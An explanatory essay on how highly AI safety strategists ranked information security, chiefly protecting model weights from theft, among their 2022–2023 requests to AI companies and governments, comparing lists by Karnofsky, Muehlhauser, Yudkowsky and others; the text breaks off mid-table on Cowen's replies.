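# How highly AI safety strategists ranked information security among their requests to AI companies and governments, 2022–2023

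## What strategists asked for, and four ways an ask can rank high

Information security is the protection of data, systems and people from theft, tampering and spying, by technical, physical and personnel measures. In 2022 and 2023 it appeared on many of the lists that AI safety strategists wrote of things AI companies and governments should do. These strategists studied how advanced AI might cause extreme harm, up to human extinction, and tried to turn that study into requests. They use "ask" to mean a specific thing they want a company or government to do, such as letting an outside auditor test each model before release, and a request like "make AI safe" is too vague to qualify.

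Few people worked on AI safety strategy. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about the field, and 107 responded (*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*). Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the survey and paid for much else in the field. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, puts its total resources from its main backer, Good Ventures, in the billions of dollars, though AI was only one of its causes.

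The same people also appear in several roles. Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance (the norms, laws and institutions that shape AI's effects) and sat on the board of Anthropic, an AI company. Holden Karnofsky, who published lists of asks for companies and governments in 2023, was his colleague. So five lists that mention security may reflect fewer than five independent judgements.

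### What a thief gets, and what security covers

Most of the security asks concern a model's weights, which are the numbers a language model uses in the many multiplications and additions that produce its text. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The trained weights hold nearly everything the company paid for, and anyone with a copy of the file containing them and suitable computers can run the model.

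*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Reproducing the weights without copying them takes chips, data and engineering tricks, whereas a thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

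Copying an ordinary commercial program also spares the thief the cost of writing it, but the theft of a word processor mostly hurts its maker. Stealing a model that can help with cyberattacks may hurt people who have never dealt with the company. A thief can retrain the model for new purposes at little cost. Many of its safeguards sit in the weights themselves, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026) a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted version. The company can no longer watch for abuse or close an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thieves also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards caution.

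RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if a leak by somebody with legitimate access does not count as theft. Either way, strategists in 2022 and 2023 argued mainly from a forecast and from thefts of other kinds of secrets.

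A security ask covers buildings and staff as well as computer networks. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) asked for stringent cyber, physical and personnel security for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, both during and after training. The breadth makes sense because model weights can be stolen in different ways. *AI security*, a guide from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, mentions attacks that read secrets from the physical behaviour of chips and an employee who copies files to a personal account. Technical measures include interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it, physical measures include isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, and personnel measures include background checks and programmes to catch disloyal insiders.

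Weights are easier to protect than the know-how behind them. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is comparatively easy to notice, and a company can keep them in a few places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak through a chat at a conference. This know-how is also worth stealing, because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company could therefore meet a strict ask about weights and still lose much of its lead.

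Protecting weights does not block two other routes to a model's capabilities. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, without needing access to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale. In open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, after which, RAND notes, there is no value in guarding particular copies.

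### Ladish and Heim's case for priority

In 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out why people worried about AI should make security a priority. They were writing for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, and they spoke for themselves rather than their employers. Theirs is the first statement of the case in the period, and it runs roughly as follows:

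1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human or greater abilities, could cause human extinction, so its developers should be extremely cautious.
2. Governments and rival developers will see AGI as valuable and will try to steal it, or the means of building it.
3. Successful theft would help less cautious actors to build AGI and would add to the competitive pressure on everyone else.
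4. Better security therefore reduces the risk, by keeping the technology from incautious hands and by easing the race.
5. Because the attackers will include well-funded states, and because AI projects are so hard to defend, ordinary corporate security will not be enough.
6. Security is difficult to add late, so the work should start now.

On the second step, Ladish and Heim observed that whether a state tries to steal a model depends on whether it believes the model is strategically important, rather than whether it actually is. They expected states' interest to grow as the models became useful for propaganda, hacking or commerce. They cited as a precedent the Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies in 2011–2013.

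The fifth step gets the most detail. The paper that introduced GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had 31 authors. Each developer had a laptop and needed some access to the models. Their work also relied on cloud services, outside suppliers and an operating system whose core alone has over 20 million lines of code. The people were probably the weakest part. In 2020 attackers, probably teenagers, manipulated a small number of Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates, among others. Lapsus$, a group also probably made up of teenagers, later broke into Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use.

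These examples support different conclusions. The Twitter and Nvidia break-ins show that important companies had neglected the basics, which is an argument for strong passwords and staff training. Ladish and Heim thought that good ordinary practice could have stopped the attacks or made them much more expensive. The case for nation-state-level security, which could withstand a well-funded government attacker, rests on other evidence, such as Pegasus, spyware that can take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything and that costs governments millions of dollars.

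One reader replied that companies could probably keep out most attackers, but that stopping the best-resourced states would require treaties or threats. The reader also noted that espionage can sometimes lower the risk, since a developer who learns that its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners, but still expected better security to do more good than harm.

Most of the reasoning predated 2022. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser had named the same two harms, theft by incautious actors and a faster race, in a 2019 post about careers. They called this a common view among people who had studied AI strategy for several years. They estimated the demand for security experts in work on global catastrophic risks at about 3 to 15 people. Open Philanthropy had been looking for one such expert since February 2018, without success.

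Ladish and Heim went beyond career advice and wanted a whole community to give security higher priority. But they argued only that security is important, and did not compare it with alternatives such as outside audits or research on making AI do what its designers intend. A reader could therefore accept all six steps of their argument and still spend the next dollar on something else.

### Why an ask with few opponents stood out

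Relatively uncontroversial asks were worth having because there were so few of them. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 Open Philanthropy article, Muehlhauser explained that it was hard to name "intermediate goals" that would clearly improve the outcome of transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An intermediate goal is narrower than "reduce the risk from AI" and broader than a particular project, as "develop cheaper malaria vaccines" would be in global health.

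Muehlhauser worried that reaching some goals might make things worse. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger or hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum through economic growth or leave too little time for safety work. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" because nobody knows whether the effect would be positive or negative.

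A footnote works out what it costs. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit per $25,000. Now suppose the chance of doing nothing is 40%, the chance of producing 100 units is still 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value becomes

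0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 units,

or one unit per $50,000. The second grant is twice as likely to help as to hurt, yet each unit of benefit costs double. To get back to 40 units with the same risk of harm, its chance of success would have to rise from 40% to 60%.

At that time Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations were still changing too much. In 2021, after hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which goals were worth pursuing, and possibly less than a few years before. The veterans did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make the world safer.

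In such a field, an ask that few people thought harmful was attractive. The arithmetic above was not specific to security, but it shows why a modest goal that is unlikely to backfire can be a better choice than a more ambitious one that might do more harm than good. In April 2023 Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed and offered twelve policy ideas, including security requirements. That same month, the careers group 80,000 Hours added information security to its recommendations in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

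A low risk of harm does not make an ask important, though. Muehlhauser encountered this in 2021 when discussing another popular goal, making governments better informed about AI. Some people were unenthusiastic, and in some cases they objected less because they thought the goal would do harm than because they thought it would not matter much.

### Listed, ranked, agreed with, resourced

An ask can stand high in four separate ways.

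An ask is *listed* if it appears on strategists' lists. This is the easiest test to pass, since an author can add an item without removing another. An item's position on a list may mean nothing. For example, security requirements are fifth among Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, but he listed the ideas in no particular order.

It is *ranked* high if people place it above its rivals. That takes a comparison, which many lists never make.

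An ask is *agreed with* if people endorse it when asked. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports that 51 experts endorsed many safety practices in 2023. Endorsing one practice does not limit how strongly someone can endorse another.

An ask is *resourced* if people spend money and effort on it. Even a willing funder can fall short, as Open Philanthropy did when it failed to find a security expert. Companies can fall short too. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the leading AI companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

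The same ask can rank very differently on these measures. In an invented example, five advisers each give an AI company the same six asks: better security, outside audits, tests for dangerous abilities, public reporting of accidents, more safety research, and support for a licensing law. All five strongly agree with better security, but each puts a different one of the other five asks first.

Security's average place now depends on how far below first the advisers put it. If all five put it second and the other asks share the remaining places evenly, each of the others comes first, third, fourth, fifth and sixth once, for an average place of 3.8. Security has the best average, 2, although no adviser puts it first. If all five instead put it last and the other asks again share the remaining places evenly, security averages 6 and each of the others averages 3. The table also shows what happens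 if each adviser can hand out grants, one per ask, starting from the top of the list.

| Measure | All five put security second | All five put security last |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | by 5 of 5 | by 5 of 5 |
| Agreed with | by 5 of 5 | by 5 of 5 |
| Ranked first | by 0 of 5 | by 0 of 5 |
| Average place among six asks | 2, the best | 6, the worst |
| Resourced, at one grant per adviser | 0 of 5 grants | 0 of 5 grants |
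| Resourced, at two grants per adviser | 5 of 10 grants | 0 of 10 grants |

A survey of agreement would give the same result in both columns, and so would a count of the lists that include an ask. Telling the two situations apart requires making the advisers choose between asks or looking at where the money went.

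## Security among the things AI companies were asked to do

Between May 2022 and June 2023, three strategists published five lists of what a careful AI company would do. Security is on all five, but none of the strategists put it first. It is one of six requirements for a good AI project on one list and a single line among the miscellaneous ideas on another. Only Holden Karnofsky, who wrote three of the lists, came close to comparing security with the other items, and he did so mostly in a guide to careers.

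### From guarding code to guarding weights

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists what a good AGI project needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to complain that no AGI project in the world was worth joining, and an AI researcher asked him what a good one would need. He wrote this answer in 2017 and published it in 2022 with little editing. A good project needs trustworthy leaders, the ability to keep its research secret, strong operational security and a commitment to the common good. It also needs someone with a deep grasp of alignment (making AI do what its designers intend) and the authority to act on it, and enough talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals.

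Yudkowsky defined grades for each requirement. Security earns the lowest grade, "token", if strangers cannot wander through the building, and the next, "improving", if an amateur could not steal the files. To be "adequate", security must be strong enough that even a major government would need a nonroutine effort to take the code unnoticed. All staff must also pass screening like that used for government security clearances, and the AGI must run in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks.

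Yudkowsky's standard follows from his forecast that, for at least a year, developers would have AGI but could not yet use it safely to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that time, he expected, anyone with the code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. If spies from several states obtained the code, at least one government would probably misjudge the danger, and each would fear the others. Readers who expect a slower or less lethal transition have less reason to insist on this standard.

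Yudkowsky, an early advocate of strong security, thought that seeking the level above "adequate" would probably backfire. That level, "excellent", means military-grade security. A project would have to get such protection from a body able to deploy that kind of force, and it would be hard to find one that could also be trusted with command of an AGI.

A project has to pass on all six counts, so it makes little sense to ask which matters most, but some are harder than others. Yudkowsky considered a proper grasp of alignment the hardest to obtain because nobody could write instructions that would let an outsider acquire it, whereas fairly clear instructions existed for security.

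The list mentions code and ideas, but by the end of 2022 strategists were more worried about weights. Karnofsky explained why in a footnote that December: the code that trains a modern AI system may be fairly simple and worth little alone, while the weights are almost all anyone needs to make a working copy cheaply.

The footnote comes from *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), an essay about a developer on the verge of very powerful AI. Karnofsky wrote that this developer could cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, or could move too slowly and let someone less cautious cause it instead. He hoped that cautious companies and governments would together stay strong enough to contain the incautious ones. Theft makes that harder because it lets the thief catch up without doing the work.

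He sorted what cautious actors could do into six groups:

1. alignment research;
2. threat assessment, which means measuring and demonstrating how dangerous AI systems are;
3. avoiding races between developers;
4. selective information sharing, including security;
5. worldwide monitoring for dangerous projects;
6. using safe AI systems to defend against dangerous ones.

Security is part of the fourth group. Developers would share safety techniques widely, show selected parties evidence of what their systems can do, and give nobody the files that would let a hacker deploy the system.

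Security, which falls under one of the essay's six headings, is more prominent near the end, where Karnofsky named it, alignment and threat assessment as the three areas where he hoped for more effort than commercial incentives require. He then listed measures that AI projects could take straight away, such as practising decisions about what to publish and setting up boards able to put humanity ahead of profit, but did not include protecting their own models as a separate item. In the longer analysis behind the essay, he imagined a company called Magma that is about to build transformative AI, and made security one of its four main goals. Since security's place varies this much across one writer's lists, an item's place on such a list is weak evidence of how much its author cares about it.

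### One of three basics

In *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on 20 February 2023, Karnofsky (2023) addressed firms that were advancing the state of the art or might control how very powerful AI is used. He began with three basics: alignment research, strong security, and safety standards. The standards would specify which abilities make a system dangerous and what a company must do once it observes them. He wrote that companies should go "beyond what normal commercial incentives would call for" on security.

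A small calculation shows what that phrase demands. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance that someone will steal its model. The theft would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. A measure that halves the chance of theft is worth

0.05 × $500 million = $25 million

to the company, but

0.05 × $5.5 billion = $275 million

to the company and the rest of the world together. A company that looks only to its own losses will stop at $25 million. Karnofsky's ask concerns the spending between the two figures, which the shareholders would not recover.

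He also asked companies to start early, since building systems and procedures secure enough for very high-stakes AI could easily take years. They would need some staff for everyday security and others to experiment with more exotic arrangements, in preparation for a time when thieves have more to gain. The most expensive measures could wait, but later in the list Karnofsky said companies should discuss in advance when "extremely costly security measures" would become worthwhile. This makes the request easier to accept, because a company can agree to hire people and make plans without yet paying for isolated buildings or slowing its researchers down.

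Karnofsky covered all this in a few sentences, plus an expandable box on why AI is hard to secure. He spent much more space asking companies to avoid hype and to avoid speeding AI up, and he addressed counterarguments to those requests, such as the claim that society needs flashy demonstrations to understand what is coming. He concluded that avoiding hype was only his best guess. He gave no counterarguments on security, perhaps because he did not expect any. One of his reasons for wanting AI to arrive later was that companies had not yet built the security they would need.

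He was less keen on three things that some companies presented as good for society:

- restricting access to models so that people cannot use them to make pornography or misleading text and images, which he partly supported but did not see as an important way to reduce the largest risks;
- open release and other ways of making models as widely available as possible, which he called "negative (or at best neutral)" for those risks;
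- encouraging governments to pay more attention to AI, which he generally opposed at that stage, though he thought relationships with policymakers could be good.

The verdict on open release is the most relevant to security, since a company cannot guard weights that it has published. Karnofsky did not use that argument, but objected that open release could feed hype, make safety standards harder to enforce and, in the long run, spread systems more powerful than nuclear weapons. The verdict is weaker in the copy of *What AI companies can do today to help* on his own blog, Cold Takes. There he wrote only that he did not think open release was "highly beneficial" for the risks that worried him most, and that it might be beneficial in other ways. His request for strong security is worded the same in both copies.

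Two readers replied on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety field posts its work, and both wrote about governments. One agreed with almost everything but thought companies should encourage governments to pay attention, because corporations have a long record of ignoring the harm they do to others. The other thought political work was very important but nearly hopeless. Neither mentioned security. Two comments are weak evidence, but they are consistent with readers neither discussing nor disputing the security request.

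Karnofsky came closest to ranking security in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a Cold Takes piece for people choosing careers, published before the company list. He found it plausible that security was as important as alignment "in terms of how much one more good person working on it will help". This rates security highly, since his field regards alignment as its central problem. However, the comparison covers only the next person to join, and he did not estimate how much later ones would help.

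Karnofsky's family had a stake in the companies he was advising. In February he disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and held equity in both. In June he described her as a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and after readers pressed him he added that her equity in the two companies was significant. He declined to give the amount, although one reader argued that a stake of tens of billions of dollars would be far more likely to influence his opinions than one of a billion. Karnofsky accepted that the conflict might affect his views but disputed the inference that he must side with Anthropic on any particular question.

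Karnofsky's conflict of interest could bias his view of security in either direction. Spending on security beyond the commercial level costs shareholders money, so the request runs against his family's interest. But good security also protects the value of the shares, and a strict industry-wide standard would be hardest on companies with less money. The conflict bears more directly on whether a careful AI company does good by competing at the frontier, and Karnofsky placed the June disclosure beside his discussion of that question.

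### One line among the miscellaneous ideas

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Ideas for AI labs* (2023), first posted on 24 April, is a broader collection of readings on what AI companies should do, mostly with extinction-level risks in mind. Its headings include coordination between companies, transparency, publication practices, access to models and corporate governance. Security has no heading of its own, but "improve your security" appears under "Miscellanea", near items about reporting incidents and sharing windfall profits.

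Security's placement under "Miscellanea" doesn't show that it was considered minor, since the same heading includes "do more/better safety research", which people in this field consider important. Both items are probably there because Stein-Perlman deliberately left technical questions aside. The order of the ideas doesn't show their importance either. Stein-Perlman sorted some of the readings by relevance, quality and influence, but did not sort the ideas by importance.

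*Ideas for AI labs*, in its version of 9 July 2023, gives papers to read for most of its other ideas. For security, it mentions only a private reading list and notes that the list has little about what companies should actually do. If an ask is defined as a specific request, "improve your security" barely qualifies. Yudkowsky's guarded server room is specific enough, and so are Karnofsky's two kinds of staff, though less clearly. A vague instruction is also easier to agree with, since each reader can imagine a level of security that seems reasonable.

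The shortage of concrete advice was real, since Stein-Perlman's complaint was about the private list itself. But the public record may still understate how much people had thought about the subject, because work in this field often circulated privately. For example, Rethink Priorities at first released the results of its 2022 survey only to readers who requested access, and opened them to anyone with the link in July 2023.

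This collection shows, to some extent, that the pattern extends beyond Karnofsky. Stein-Perlman included security and, like the others, did not rank it above competing requests. But the collection is not an independent judgement. It links to Karnofsky's February list, his minefield essay and Yudkowsky's six requirements, so a reader of all these lists meets the same idea several times. Inclusion also did not always mean enthusiasm, since Stein-Perlman expressed excitement about most of the ideas only in general terms and named watermarking (hidden marks that identify a model or its output) as one that was not exciting.

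### Small gains and a low ceiling

In June 2023 Karnofsky set out a "playbook" for reducing the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its designers did not intend. He used the word to mean a collection of moves, each of which helps somewhat even if the others fail. He preferred it to "plan", which in his sense suits a situation where doing nothing means certain failure and several things all have to go right.

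The playbook covers the same four ways of reducing risk that he had given in the careers piece. For each, he asked how a small improvement would help, what a great success would achieve even if the other three went badly, and why people had reservations.

| Move | Small improvement | Great success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Modestly better training methods may be enough if the first AI systems of roughly human ability are easy to align | A cheap technique works even on AI far beyond human ability, and safe systems heavily outnumber dangerous ones |
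| Standards and monitoring | Leading companies adopt a loose voluntary standard and move more carefully | Governments turn the standard into law, and the United States or others enforce it abroad |
| A successful, careful AI company | It pays for safety research and develops practices that others copy | It gains a lead of several months and uses its AI to do large amounts of safety research |
| Information security | Even a state finds it difficult and unreliable to steal a powerful AI system | Little more, apart from a far-fetched case in which a secure environment contains misaligned AI that is more capable than humans |

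Security does well in the middle column. Karnofsky thought its current state was rough and that a handful of very effective people could make a large difference. It does worst in the last column, where he wrote that the idea of a great success hardly applied to security. He gave no reason, but the most likely one is that a model can be protected from theft and still be dangerous.

This fits with his earlier remark that one more person might help as much in security as in alignment. Suppose that each good person in either field lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but that extra people stop helping after the first ten in security and the first hundred in alignment. Fully staffing security would then lower the chance by 1 percentage point, and fully staffing alignment would lower it by 10. Someone choosing a job could reasonably pick either field, because the first recruit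 helps equally in both, but someone deciding which field to build up over ten years would choose alignment.

The table understates the importance of security in one respect, because the second and third moves depend on it. Karnofsky's example of a voluntary standard would forbid a company to deploy or greatly scale up a dangerous system without strong assurances of security, which outside specialists would check by trying to break in. The careful company would show others how to protect their weights, and its lead of several months would help little if a rival could steal the model in the first week. In a podcast interview, he argued more broadly that security matters in nearly every good outcome.

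Karnofsky knew of two main reasons why people were unenthusiastic about security. One was the belief that the situation was hopeless because no company could keep a determined state from stealing its AI. He replied that even imperfect protection might make each attempt take months or longer. He added that a system of standards and monitoring could include retaliation for attempted theft, and good security would make it harder to steal without getting caught. Finally, the weights alone would probably not give a thief the full benefit, because the thief might also have to reproduce the surrounding software, working procedures and development tools.

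The first reply is the strongest, because Karnofsky thought that AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. A theft that took months could come too late to matter much. His third reply is hard to reconcile with his statement in December that the weights are nearly all one needs for a working copy. Both can be true if running a model is much easier than getting the most out of it. But the more a thief needs besides the weights, the less harm the theft does, so relying heavily on this reply would weaken his case for security.

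The other group of doubters thought that people worried about AI didn't need to work on security themselves, because AI companies could hire ordinary security professionals, who need not care about extinction. Karnofsky had answered in the careers piece that AI companies struggled to find good security staff, particularly people who could balance protection against the practical needs of researchers. He also argued that the future problem would be unusual, because a powerful AI system is software, which is much harder to guard than uranium, yet it could be valuable enough for a state to make an all-out effort to steal it.

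The staff shortage explains why more people should enter the field, but not why they need to be worried about AI, since recruits who come for the salary would end the shortage just as well. A stronger answer to the doubters is that an expert hired to stop this year's attacks has little reason to prepare for a threat several years away, unless somebody at the company takes that threat seriously and pays for the work. 80,000 Hours also reports that few people, even inside frontier AI companies, have both security skills and AI expertise.

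### Why an endorsed ask got little emphasis

Karnofsky did not think his playbook reflected a consensus. He wrote that standards and security seemed to get "little emphasis" from people working to reduce existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparable disaster). He described careful AI companies as "highly controversial" and said much of his audience assumed that they did more harm than good.

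A month earlier, experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues had broadly endorsed security measures. This is consistent with Karnofsky's account, because the survey recorded whether people agreed with a practice, while he was describing where a community put its attention. Both kinds of doubter in the playbook could have strongly endorsed security measures and still been unlikely to make a career of security. Someone who expects companies to hire their own security staff can strongly agree that they should, but choose to work on alignment research. Someone who thinks states will steal the models anyway can still want companies to stop less capable thieves.

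The survey also went to experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, a broader group than the community Karnofsky meant. His remark was an impression, and he offered no count of jobs, grants or articles to support it. 80,000 Hours had added information security to its priority careers that April, which is some evidence against his impression. Stein-Perlman's collection fits it better, with dozens of papers on other subjects and no public reading under the security item.

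## Security among the things governments were asked to do

Karnofsky asked much less of governments than of companies in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, which he published on Cold Takes on 24 February 2023, four days after his list for companies. He wrote that he was nervous about most ways in which governments might get involved in AI at that stage, because nobody knew much about the situations that would matter most. He wanted governments to keep their options open, since they find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that they would think too much about beating other countries to powerful AI and too little about the danger it could pose to everyone at once.

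His suggestions were modest. Governments should avoid premature action, including more research on making AI capable, and should hire and train people who understood the risks. Voters should keep terrible people out of power. His top concrete suggestion was to invest in intelligence on how far other countries had got with AI. He then added four things that seemed worth doing and "relatively low-downside":

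- funding alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US defence research agency, which together spend over $10 billion a year;
- keeping options open for future monitoring and regulation;
- building relationships with leading AI researchers and organisations;
- encouraging and amplifying investment in information security.

Karnofsky listed security last of the four, which may mean nothing, but he explicitly put foreign intelligence first, so this is one of the few lists on which a strategist ranked something else above security.

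He included security because governments are often better than companies at stopping determined, well-funded thieves. They could help the key AI companies with strong security, he wrote, and "even enforce" it. Enforcement is harder to reconcile with his wish that governments avoid committing themselves to specific regulations, because a legal duty may outlast its usefulness, while an agency can withdraw experts it has lent to a company. His "low-downside" label therefore fits help better than enforcement, a difference he did not discuss.

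Karnofsky's advice on intelligence can also conflict with his advice on security once several governments follow it. He wanted each government to know whether its rivals were close to dangerous AI, partly because a government that did not know might start a needless race. A Chinese official with the same worry would want information from inside American companies, and good security would make that harder to get. The conflict is smaller if companies protect the weights, which a thief would need, but let others learn roughly what their models can do, since credible test results may be enough to reassure a rival government.

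### Twelve ideas in no order

Two months later Muehlhauser was willing to ask for much more. On 17 April 2023 he published twelve policy ideas for the United States, after many requests for such ideas since the latest advances in AI. He thought the country generally over-regulated, but he considered ambitious regulation justified for AI because about half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance that it would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

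Muehlhauser owned no shares in Anthropic and was not paid to sit on its board, but as a board member he had responsibilities to the company, and many of these rules would have applied to it. He presented the ideas as his own rather than those of Anthropic or Open Philanthropy.

Two of the twelve are entirely about security. Idea 5 is the "extra-stringent" security requirement for frontier models, which would apply both during and after training. Security during training matters because thieves can steal a model before it is finished. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and think tanks, explains that training can take months and that companies commonly save copies of a model partway through. A thief who takes a late copy gets most of what the company has paid for. Idea 8 would fund research on defensive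 security.

Muehlhauser treated security much as he treated safety, proposing a legal requirement and research funding for each. Idea 6 would require extra-stringent testing, in almost the same words that idea 5 uses for security. Idea 7 would fund research on alignment, on how models work inside and on how to evaluate them, and idea 8 would fund security research. He was more confident about idea 8. He warned that badly specified funding under idea 7 could widen the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, but wrote of idea 8 that "even the broadest funding strategy would help". This is the closest he came in the post to saying that security work is hard to get wrong, and he was writing about the research rather than the legal requirement.

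Three other ideas also involve security. Idea 9 would create a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could work together on safety and security. Idea 10 would require companies to report certain AI incidents, under rules modeled partly on those for data breaches. Idea 11 would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI, including harm from negligent security.

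Liability could give companies a selfish reason to spend beyond the commercial level, which Karnofsky had asked them to do voluntarily. Recall the company facing a 10% chance of a theft that would cost it $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. Halving that chance was worth $25 million to the company and $275 million to everyone together. If the victims could recover all their losses, the company itself would gain the full $275 million. If they could recover only a fifth, because it is hard to trace an attack back to a stolen model, the company would gain

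0.05 × ($500 million + $1 billion) = $75 million.

A court would also need some standard for deciding which security practices were negligent. Idea 5 could supply one.

Muehlhauser listed the twelve proposals "in no order", so they are not a ranking. He included only those he tentatively thought would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, and deliberately left out several well-known proposals. For example, he omitted a national computing facility for researchers because he guessed that it would speed up AI and increase the number of people able to train dangerous models.

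He wrote that none of the twelve ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. He added that many experts supported each idea and many opposed it. He made no exception for security, but he was describing all twelve ideas together and named no opponents.

### Why a security rule may need a licence

Idea 4 would require developers to get a government licence before building a frontier model. Muehlhauser wrote that without licensing, policies such as the security requirements "are hard to implement". The post omits most of his reasoning, including his reason for this claim. He did say that licensing would help the government see where companies were developing potentially dangerous models and control how those models spread. His argument is probably that inspectors cannot check the security of a project they don't know about.

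Anderljung and colleagues gave a fuller argument in July. A regulator that relies on fines acts only after a company has broken a rule. This can work when the company can repair the damage, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it. A licence lets the regulator check security first, and it has to cover development too because thieves can strike before release. The white paper's first example of a licence condition is security good enough to protect the model from theft.

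The United States already controls some dangerous things at the research stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them. Most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the federal government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

A developer could evade licensing by training a model on computers that the government does not know about. Muehlhauser's idea 3 would therefore track the most advanced chips and require a licence to gather large numbers of them in one place. Idea 2 would build features into the chips that could help to verify compliance. Someone who agrees that an AI company should screen its staff and lock its server rooms may not expect a rule requiring this to involve a register of chips.

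This matters for an ask that looks uncontroversial on its own. Suppose that 90% of legislators favour strict security for frontier models and 50% favour licensing, and that each will vote for a bill only if they like both parts. A bill that combines the two gets at most 50% of the votes, because nobody who dislikes licensing will support it. It gets at least

90% + 50% − 100% = 40%,

which happens if everyone who dislikes security is among those who like licensing. A survey that asked only about security would record 90% support for a measure that could not win a majority.

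Licensing had opponents. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. The white paper, which thanked Howard for his feedback, included the concentration of power among the dangers of its own proposal, along with abuse by governments and capture of the regulator by industry. It said that licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI and might be too heavy a burden for the models of the time, and it suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

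Others wanted security and licensing together. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, called for a licensing regime under which companies could not freely share models above a certain size and capability, and would have to guarantee their security before deploying them. That would also restrict open release, so its supporters would likely object too. The American public seems to have been fairly receptive to licensing. In polls that the white paper cites, 52% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and 70% did in a later survey.

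A licensing regulator that collects detailed information about frontier models also becomes a target for theft. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to maintain high security, collect only the information they clearly need and let few people see it.

In 2023 a security rule could probably have worked without licensing, even if it would have been "hard", as Muehlhauser said. So few companies could afford to train a frontier model that a regulator could have found them without a register. A law could have set minimum security standards for companies whose training runs exceeded a certain size, enforced by inspections and fines. A fine cannot recover a stolen model, but the threat of one can change how a company behaves beforehand. The case for licensing gets stronger as training gets cheaper and the number of developers grows. Governments could fund security research and relax antitrust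 law without licensing, so the difficulty mainly affects requirements imposed on companies.

### What Cowen tolerated and what he opposed

The economist Tyler Cowen was an early critic of attempts to slow AI down. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), a column of 3 April, he argued that a pause would damage American national security and accomplish very little. Later that month he reprinted Muehlhauser's twelve ideas on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and replied to them in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023).

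Cowen accepted some of the ideas, provided that regulators applied them liberally. He pointed out that each new iPhone needs regulatory approval, and that this has not held back progress much. He would not say whether ideas 3 to 6 met this condition, because he did not know how strict the standards would be or who would apply them.

| Muehlhauser's ideas | Connection to theft and copying | Cowen's reply |
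|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | Slow the spread of powerful models | No clear verdict |
| 1. Limits on access through an API | Make distillation harder | Probably opposed |
| 2. Security features on chips | Help to verify that companies follow the rules | Strongly opposed |
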